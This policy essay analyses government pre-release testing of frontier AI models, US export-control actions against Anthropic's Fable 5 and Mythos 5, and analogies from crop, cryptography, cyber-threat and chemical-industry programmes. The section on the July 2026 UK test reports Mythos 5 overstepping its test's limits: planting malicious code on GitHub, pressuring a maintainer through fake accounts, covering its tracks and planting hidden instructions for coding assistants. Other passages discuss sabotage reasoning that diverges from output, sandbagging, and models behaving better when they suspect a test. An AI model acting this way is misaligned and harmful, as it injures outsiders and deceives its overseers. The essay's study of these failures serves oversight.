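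Short tests before release can also miss behaviour that develops over long periods of use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the model's most concerning behaviour emerged only during internal use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use, but such behaviour is difficult to provoke in a day. A government that tests a model only once, shortly before release, would face the same problem. Continuing access, including to records of internal use, would help more than a few extra days of testing.

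Some tests depend on seeing a model's written reasoning. In one, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) starts a model partway through an act of sabotage and checks whether it continues. AISI found that when Mythos Preview continued after earlier reasoning about sabotage, its reasoning and its visible output disagreed in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for two earlier Claude models. A tester who saw only the output could have mistaken much of that work for honest effort.

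But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found in pre-release tests that models are becoming harder to assess from their visible reasoning. Testers will therefore increasingly need access to models' internal states and more information about how developers trained them. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, similarly argues that evaluations must be hard for a model to game.

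CAISI may also have no access at all to models from some developers, such as Meta, that have no announced agreement with it. The September reports said Britain might lose early access, but UK AISI's later results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that it could still test at least one new OpenAI model. The results do not establish whether it had the model before the public did.

### Testers' staff, money and computing power

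UK AISI had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff, which is rapid growth for a public body. Over the same period, though, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone has doubled every few months.

Its budget of £66 million a year (roughly $88 million) equals about half a day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Comparing it with Anthropic's spending on testing would be fairer, but developers rarely publish such figures.

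Computing costs add up as well. UK AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes, for each attempt at The Last Ones. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, an attempt that used the full allowance would cost $1,000. Testing seven models on two ranges, with ten attempts per model on each range, would cost $140,000. The institute can afford that, but it would have to pay again for each new version and for every other danger it tests for.

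A low limit on tokens can also make a model look safer than it is. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100 million token limit, so a determined attacker with more money might get better results than the testers did. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that computing costs and the pace of new models were straining evaluators across the field. Developers could help by giving government testers free computing time, though testers would then depend on developers for that too.

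### The UK test of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The system was running an exercise to compare an old cyber range with a new one, and seven models made 122 attempts during the exercise. UK AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

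According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the attempts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted this way in 9 of its 43 attempts, or about one in five.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake accounts to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people harmful files and tried to plant hidden instructions for their AI coding tools. In another case, a model posted public messages offering to work with other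 models on the same challenge, and later models found and used the accounts it had left behind.

The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real harm. It stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The institute admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

The test was partly to blame. In some attempts, a faulty prompt led models to conclude that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. UK AISI also had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with safety training did not need the instruction. However, Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some attempts where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

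#### Whether the model thought the people were real

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) examined why Mythos 5 acted as it did. The model had referred to its targets as "personas", so it might have mistaken them for characters in the exercise.

To test this, Järviniemi and colleagues went back to just before the attack. They took the summary the model used to keep track of its work and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, this time with simulated replies and no internet access. As they added information, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in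 3 of 25 samples.

The researchers think Mythos 5 was reasoning towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. The pattern is persuasive evidence for this interpretation, but a model's written reasoning may not accurately reflect why it acts.

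A larger study put eight models through 100 simulated challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the other six in between zero and 8 per cent. GPT-6 Astra usually wrote in its reasoning that the replies to its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Newer Claude models rarely or never attacked, but they were also better at recognising tests. Anthropic may have made them safer, or they may behave better when they suspect a test.

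Access by agreement helped reveal a serious danger in this case. UK AISI had a model without its usual filters, could read its full reasoning, and agreed with Anthropic that a few researchers on each side could analyse the unredacted transcripts. But the institute discovered the behaviour through a security alarm during a test meant to measure something else, so the discovery gives little reason to assume that its planned tests would have caught it.

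### Rules for dangerous tests

The incident shows that testing carries risks, and that an access agreement should settle who controls those risks. It is not a good argument against government testing, because private testers have had similar accidents. Anthropic traced four other incidents to tests built by a single evaluation partner, which had told models that they were in a simulation and then accidentally connected them to the internet.

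The unfiltered model versions that testers need are also the most dangerous to run. Developers and government testers could agree in advance which filters testers may disable, on which computers and for which tests. They could also keep a separate monitor running and allow it to stop the model.

*Internet access.* UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access, and has added live monitoring and extra checks that tasks are solvable. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident and resumed most testing around the start of October. The pause of about two months was probably unavoidable, but it was twice as long as the 30 days of access in the American order. Agreements should therefore provide for another qualified tester to take over.

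UK AISI had connected the model to the internet and switched off its filters, while Anthropic had trained it. If the maintainer had accepted the code and a company that used it had lost $5 million, Britain's non-binding memoranda would have been a poor basis for deciding who should pay. A sensible rule would make whoever runs the test compensate outsiders, unless the developer had concealed a danger it knew about. Without such a rule, a cautious developer has a good reason to withhold its unfiltered models.

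Agreements should also require prompt warnings to outsiders and a search for earlier accidents. UK AISI notified GitHub and the people affected, and by August it had scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### What the published results leave out

The published tests are a selective sample. Officials may keep the most alarming findings secret, and developers may object to publishing embarrassing ones, but an institute that needs funding has a reason to publicise its successes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the public record makes government testing look better or worse than it is.

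No one can know what tests would have found in models that officials never received. Those models could be worse than the tested ones, because a developer that expects bad results has more reason to refuse access. They could also be ordinary models from companies that had no time for testers.

It is also hard to tell how much the government's tests added. Suppose officials find that Heron, a model from the fictional developer Larch, can break into water pumps. If Larch already knew, the test only confirmed the danger. That is still useful if Larch would have kept quiet, but it is weaker evidence that government expertise is valuable.

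The institutes could answer much of this by keeping a confidential register. For each new frontier model, they would record when they requested and received it, how deep their access was, and how long they had to test it. They would also list each serious finding, whether the developer already knew about it, and what the developer changed before release. An auditor could publish the totals without revealing dangerous details. After a year or two, officials could compare the findings with problems that emerged after release and see whether testers with longer or deeper access had caught more of them.

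Experiments could show how much access testers need. UK AISI has already run a game to compare ten ways of detecting "sandbagging", which is when a model deliberately performs below its real ability. Developers could similarly hide known dangers in test models and give teams of testers black-box, grey-box or white-box access for either one week or six. If the teams with less access found nearly all the dangers, current agreements would probably be adequate. If they regularly missed dangers that the other teams found, governments would have strong grounds to ask for more access, and to consider compelling it if developers refused.

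## How voluntary the arrangements are in practice

The case for compelling access depends partly on how free developers already are to refuse it. Executive Order 14409 sets no penalty for a developer that declines to take part, and CAISI has announced none. But in four episodes between June and October 2026, American officials restricted a model or reportedly told developers who could have access to one. Published letters, company statements and testimony document part of what happened, and the rest comes from unnamed sources, some of whom had an interest in defending one side.

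### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, has strong filters against hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to selected cyber defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), American officials and UK AISI were among those who tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before release.

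Most of the following account comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that it had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Officials spent hours the next day asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company was then given 90 minutes to take both models down. David Sacks publicly confirmed part of this account, writing that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026).

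At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and violations carried criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded that his own access ended at 9:59 p.m. the same day.

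The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks described it as enabling a cyber weapon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in making the jailbreak look minor, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed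 out of proportion.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter.

Officials also gave two reasons that call for different remedies. Sacks wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak. An unnamed official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first strengthen its own defences. A better filter would deal with the jailbreak but would not give agencies more time to repair their networks.

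A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and that nobody had objected. In Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company said that the government had approved the release. If either account is right, a developer can cooperate with officials before a release and still lose its model three days later, as Anthropic did.

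### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a single company a confidential letter, known as an "is informed" letter, saying that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, and BIS does not have to publish a rule or invite comments first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The June letter was far broader, because it applied to foreigners of every nationality.

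Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a regulation meant to keep American products from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the letter could apply to a French engineer in San Francisco.

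The main difficulty is that someone who uses Fable never receives the model. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on a server. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things the government might be controlling:

- *The weights.* These fit export law best, but ordinary users never get them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including researchers who might be needed to fix the problem.
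- *The answers.* An answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item, such as a hacking tool. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole.
- *Access to the running model.* This is what the letter restricted, and it is the hardest to call an export.

BIS wrote in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

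The government could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to compiled software, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes recover the source code from compiled software, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country does not cover it. The comparison is good, and together with BIS's earlier opinions it makes a ban on all foreign access look legally weak. Rozenshtein nevertheless considers the government's authority plausible.

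A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. BIS could therefore send another such letter before a court has ruled on whether the first was lawful.

Two Republicans and two Democrats in the House also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets for emerging technologies (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). That may be true of such letters in general, but it does not settle whether the 2018 act required more.

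### GPT-5.6 and the choice of partners

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners instead of the public, writing that the government had requested this. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Sam Altman calling this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI also said it did not think such a process should be "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

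OpenAI said that officials asked for the limit, but did not say what they would have done if the company had refused. Nobody has published an order or a licence requirement for GPT-5.6, so a customer who objected to the delay would have had little to challenge in court.

It is less clear who chose the partners. OpenAI wrote that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which might just mean that OpenAI sent officials a list. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described the partners as government-approved.

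On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that officials were now dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had previously run their own partner programmes. The White House replied that participation was voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Both statements could be true if developers are free to stay out but officials choose the partners of those that join. The executive order says only that the two sides should "collaborate" on choosing partners.

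In Anthropic's case, documents support part of CNBC's report. Lutnick attached a list of permitted organisations to his letter of 26 June. Four days later, with the controls lifted, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more partners. There is less public evidence about OpenAI's partners.

Control over the list of who gets early access is valuable because a bank that gets a model with strong hacking abilities early can fix its systems before its competitors can. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy group, imagines officials giving one political party's national committee early access before an election and refusing the other's. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders could not easily find out because the criteria are unpublished.

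### The request to test before Britain

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Its sources were a senior American official and another unnamed person, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The stated purpose of the request was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

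Anthropic had already withheld its model Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute. The company wrote in its announcement that only American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to widen access (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Kelly reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

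The American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But UK AISI helped test Fable 5 before its release in June. That is consistent with the official's statement only if American testers had finished with the model first, and Anthropic's account does not include the order of testing.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had already reversed its request and that developers could again give UK AISI models before release. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), so the evidence for the reversal, like much of the evidence for the original request, comes from press reports.

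### Real dangers, or permission without rules

Defenders of the June directive can argue that officials faced a real danger and had no better tool. A company that both sides trusted had warned them about a model that Anthropic itself considered exceptionally good at hacking. Officials asked Anthropic to act before they ordered it to, and the executive order's process for reviewing new models did not yet exist. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out the argument that a careful government stops the export first and judges the technical merits later. Later events made the general worry look reasonable. In July OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Mythos 5 attacked real people in a British test, although neither incident involved a user getting past Fable's filters.

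The breadth of the directive is harder to defend. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a long list of American organisations. He could probably have exempted at least the employees in his first letter, which would have let the company's whole staff work on the repair.

Critics see a permission system that Congress never passed and officials never published. The Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. It concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that some licensing may be necessary but calls this version arbitrary, because officials acted after release and without agreed thresholds. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, described the approvals as "almost vibes-based",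 according to PYMNTS.

Kessler's testimony to Congress is the best evidence for the critics. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's pathway, which the order calls voluntary.

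The threat can influence a developer even if nobody repeats it. Suppose officials ask Larch, the fictional developer, to delay its model Heron for 12 days. Heron would earn $2 million a day, so agreeing costs Larch $24 million. If Larch refuses and officials shut Heron down for 18 days, as they did Fable, it loses $36 million in sales and perhaps another $84 million from customers who never return, for a total of $120 million. Larch is therefore better off agreeing if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 20 per cent (24/120). The minimum fine under S.5061, Senator Warner's access bill, would be $1.8 million for the same 18 days. Refusing a request under a voluntary arrangement backed by export controls could therefore cost a developer more than refusing under a compulsory one.

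OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree, such as sharing the officials' concerns about GPT-5.6 or wanting to protect its government business. Anthropic's treatment also may not show what other companies should expect, because Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. Sacks denied that the dispute and the directive were connected, but Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, responded to the directive by celebrating his earlier decision to expel the company.

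The two readings are compatible. Officials may have acted in June because they were alarmed, and then found that developers would accept informal requests. On the present evidence, a developer with an ordinary model can probably ignore the arrangements safely, but one with a model as capable as Mythos takes a serious risk if it refuses a direct request.

### Safeguards a statute could supply

On 4 August, Senator Warner and four other Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it restricts models. In their letter, which Warner's office published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), they made nine requests and called for a statutory framework. The table compares the main safeguards they asked about with the events of June. The last column lists a way a statute could provide each safeguard.

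| Safeguard | What happened in June | What a statute could require |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Anthropic had to comply as soon as the letter arrived | A few days to respond, except in a defined emergency |
| Reasons and evidence | The letter gave no details, and Anthropic says it got only verbal evidence | A written finding, with secret parts shown to cleared staff, and a right to reply |
| Consistent criteria | Anthropic says models that stayed on sale could do the same things | The same test for equally capable models, with minor jailbreaks treated differently from serious ones |
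| A responsible decision-maker | Commerce acted without interagency review | A named official who must consult the agencies with relevant expertise |
| Time limits | The restriction applied "until further notice" | Automatic expiry unless officials renew it with reasons |
| Appeal | Anthropic negotiated in private, and a customer sued | Quick reconsideration, then a court |
| Records of informal requests | OpenAI disclosed the request about GPT-5.6 itself | A written record of every request to delay or change a model |
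| Continuity for users | American, allied and infrastructure users all lost access | Exemptions for users who pose little risk |

Some of these safeguards would slow officials down. If attackers were using a jailbreak to break into hospital computer systems, a three-day notice requirement would give them more time to do it. A statute could let officials act at once but make the order lapse after, say, ten days unless they had given the developer written reasons. Under that rule, Anthropic would still have lost Fable on 12 June, but it could have answered specific evidence within days.

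A new statute would also do little if officials could avoid it by sending an "is informed" letter, or by mentioning one in a phone call. Congress would need to specify when export controls may be used against a hosted model and require officials to report informal requests, at least to a congressional committee in secret. The reporting duty should fall on officials because a company that had agreed to such a request might never complain.

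The senators also warned that unpredictable restrictions drive customers towards Chinese models. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. Published rules would let customers judge how likely a supplier is to suddenly lose a model, though they would not remove the risk.

### Allied governments that depend on goodwill

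Britain's agreements are with companies, but American officials can decide whether those companies keep to them. None of the changes in UK AISI's access since June required a decision by the British government. The June directive covered UK AISI along with every other foreign body, but by late July the institute was testing Mythos 5 again. It reportedly lost early access to new models in September and regained it in October.

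There is a reasonable argument for testing in America first, since a short head start might let American agencies fix their most important systems, and fewer copies of the model would be at risk of theft in the meantime. But British hospitals use much of the same software, so early access would help them prepare too.

How much testing time Britain loses by waiting for the Americans depends on the release date. Suppose the developer Larch gives its model Heron to American testers on 1 September and plans to release it on 1 October. If the Americans use all 30 days and Britain has to wait, UK AISI gets no time with the model before the public does. If both governments start together, each gets 30 days. As a compromise, the Americans could have the first ten days, leaving UK AISI with 20.

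The United States would also lose the benefit of a second group of skilled testers, who may catch what the first group misses, especially when neither has much time. UK AISI noticed Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders in July, and Anthropic relied on the institute's help to test Fable's safeguards.

Britain could ask Washington for a written agreement that set a maximum American head start and required notice before any change. Even a non-binding agreement would be an improvement, because it would be between the two governments that make the decision. Parliament could instead make access a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain, which would give a developer a legal reason to refuse an informal American request. This would not help against a formal export ban, because the developer could not obey both governments and might have to leave the British market.

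British ministers seem to want more than restored access. Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the government was preparing to push for tougher AI security measures and international regulation. But the White House has not answered Conner's question about whether its August framework restricts sharing with foreign governments. Until it does, allies cannot know whether the October reversal changed a rule or only one decision.

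### What would show that developers can decline

The clearest evidence that the arrangements are voluntary would be a developer that refused a specific request about a model roughly as capable as the best already on sale, released it anyway, and then faced no export restrictions, canceled contracts or unexplained investigations. Officials have little reason to care about a weaker model. Ideally, the company would also have no other dispute with the administration.

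No published case shows a developer refusing a government request without penalty. Anthropic refused a request in June and lost its models for 18 days. OpenAI agreed to one and waited 12 days. Meta has no announced agreement with CAISI and has faced no known penalty, but this is weak evidence that developers can refuse freely, because nobody has reported that officials asked Meta for a model and it declined.

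Officials could provide better evidence by publishing how many requests they make, how many developers refuse, and how the government responds to refusals. They could also publicly promise not to use export controls against a developer merely for staying out of the framework, while remaining free to act on a specific danger they found by other means. Kessler's answer to Bera implied the opposite, so he or his successor would have to withdraw it. For Britain, the equivalent evidence would be UK AISI receiving a new American model before the US government had finished its own tests, without objection from Washington.

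## What other sectors show about voluntary sharing

If developers are free to decline, they will keep cooperating only while they have a reason to. Five older American arrangements show what those reasons can be. Crop developers and airline pilots have shared information with officials for decades. A review of cryptography papers worked briefly and then faded, and a system for sharing cyber threats came to depend on one company. A chemical industry programme signed up many firms, but it is unclear whether it made them cleaner.

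### Genetically engineered crops

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has consulted with developers of genetically engineered crops since the mid-1990s. A developer meets with officials to identify possible problems, such as a new allergen. It then runs its own tests and sends the FDA a summary of its safety assessment. The FDA considers the consultation complete when no safety or regulatory issues remain.

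Almost every developer of bioengineered foods seems to have taken part in FDA's voluntary consultations. In its *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001), FDA counted more than 45 completed consultations and said it believed that every developer with such a food on the American market had consulted it first. Daily Intake's *FDA Encourages Participation in Voluntary Plant Biotechnology Consultation Program* (2019) reported a total of 184 by April 2019. That is about eight a year between the two counts, few enough for a small group of reviewers to handle.

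The law gave food developers a strong reason to consult FDA voluntarily. FDA can seize unsafe food and seek to have its sellers prosecuted, and any new substance that counts as a food additive needs its approval. Calgene, for example, had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into its Flavr Savr tomato. If it had wrongly assumed that the resulting enzyme needed no approval, it would have been selling illegal food. Calgene settled the question by consulting FDA before it sold the tomato.

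A completed consultation could also help a developer in a later lawsuit. Cochran's *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* describes it as a credential that the developer had met the "prevailing standard of care". Food companies probably added to the pressure to consult. In 2000 they had to recall taco shells and other products containing StarLink, a maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed. After the recall, buyers had little reason to accept a crop whose developer had not consulted FDA.

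FDA nevertheless proposed in January 2001 to make developers notify it at least 120 days before selling a new engineered food. It expected genetic engineering to introduce substances that people had never eaten, and some of the public doubted that companies would keep sharing information voluntarily. FDA had no new evidence that the foods already on sale were unsafe. The proposal was closer to an access duty than to an approval requirement. Consumers Union wanted mandatory approval, while the free-market group CEI argued that brand reputation and legal liability already gave companies enough reason to sell safe food.

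FDA never finalised the rule, and its *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties* still lists the consultation programme, along with voluntary meetings for developers of genome-edited plants. Opponents of a mandate have so far been largely right, at least about participation.

Their case is weaker on the quality of the information FDA received. Developers send summaries, so officials normally do not see the raw results. The Government Accountability Office recommended in *Genetically Modified Foods* (2002) that FDA check the underlying data for a random sample of products. A year later the biologist Doug Gurian-Sherman, who reviewed some of the consultation files for a consumer group, found that developers had sometimes declined to supply extra data that FDA asked for. A company could therefore gain the credential of taking part while withholding data that officials had requested.

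### Cryptography papers

In the late 1970s, university researchers began to publish strong encryption methods, and the NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break. The first encounters were hostile. In 1977, an NSA employee, writing as a private individual, warned a professional society that presenting papers on encryption might violate arms export law. The Patent Office then imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, who faced two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. The office withdrew the order after public protests.

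*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the compromise that followed. A group of nine, made up of researchers, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel, rejected compulsory review, partly because they expected researchers to cooperate more willingly with a voluntary system. Authors would send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. If the NSA objected, an author could appeal to a committee of five, three of them chosen by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or follow the advice.

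By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 cryptography papers under a voluntary system and objected to two, and the parties settled both cases amicably. Wallerstein gives three reasons to be careful about copying the system. The field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the subject as well as anyone. Troublesome papers were rare, so most authors lost nothing by cooperating.

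Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought voluntary review might be a first step towards compulsory review. The NSA, by contrast, worried that as more researchers entered the field, it might miss a "blockbuster" paper that could do serious damage.

The review arrangement seems to have faded as the field grew. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox, but the activist John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it online. By the 1990s the government was relying mainly on export controls to limit the spread of encryption. The review can fairly be called a success for its first year or two, but it was never tested on an author who had a lot to lose by agreeing.

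### Cyber threats

Companies under cyberattack often have information that would help others, such as the internet address an attacker is using. Before 2015, they had no ready way to share this information with the government, according to GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015*, and their lawyers worried that sharing it could lead to lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 dealt with both problems. It protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a threat with officials or with each other. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks, built a free automated system to carry the information.

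DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), from the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, measured how much organisations used it:

| Year | Participating organisations | Threat indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
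| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The 93 per cent fall between 2020 and 2022 happened largely because one federal body, which had supplied about nine million indicators, stopped sharing them. FedScoop reported that it stopped because of "unspecified security concerns" about moving data into the system. The recovery in 2024 also came mostly from one participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined that March. It added more than four million indicators to each of two collections, while all other participants combined supplied fewer than 2.3 million.

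Legal protection removed a deterrent to sharing but gave companies little incentive to do it. A participant could receive everyone else's indicators for free without contributing any. DHS OIG (2020) had already found that participants shared too little, and the later review blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit new ones. The few private participants who answered the inspector general's questions found the system useful, but only 10 of the 135 organisations asked replied, and they may have been the most enthusiastic.

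The protection has also become unreliable. The law expired in September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods, with gaps. Starks reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026) that it will expire again on 11 December 2026 and that 35 business groups want a ten-year extension. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has refused to allow one unless Congress also restricts officials' contacts with social media companies. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that share threat data, has seen little change among existing members but thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share data.

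#### The move to mandatory reports

Congress had decided by 2022 that voluntary sharing was not enough. Large attacks on customers of the software company SolarWinds and on the Colonial Pipeline had shown how little officials learned about serious incidents. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act requires operators to report a substantial incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

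No operator has yet had to report under the act, because the duty begins only when CISA issues a final rule. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed its legal deadline of October 2025, and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that the rule was still pending on 10 November and that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. The final version is not public. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* lists the disputed points, including which companies are covered, which incidents count, and how the rule overlaps with other reporting rules.

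With a delay like this, a statute might not quickly replace voluntary AI testing. President Biden signed the reporting act in March 2022, almost four years and nine months ago. If an AI access law passed in January 2027 and took as long to come into force, it would not bind developers until about October 2031. Congress could avoid much of this delay by putting the starting date in the statute.

### Responsible Care

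In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies feared much stricter regulation, and in 1988 their American trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. At first they reported on their own progress, and the association had no effective penalty for those that fell short.

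Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used federal records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by how harmful it was, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and by some measures more slowly.

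This is probably because membership improved a company's reputation whether or not the company changed, and dirty companies had the most to gain from that. Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) compared four industry programmes and found some support for this explanation. The forestry industry's programme, which did expel members, tended to attract cleaner companies.

Later evidence is more mixed. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found in 2013 that members' plants released about 16 per cent more pollution, adjusted for toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members, but in a companion study they found that the programme had reduced accidents by more than half. Members may have kept the promises that were in their own interest, since an explosion destroys the company's own plant while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. The association has required outside certification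 since the mid-2000s, and these results are weak evidence of how well the reformed programme works.

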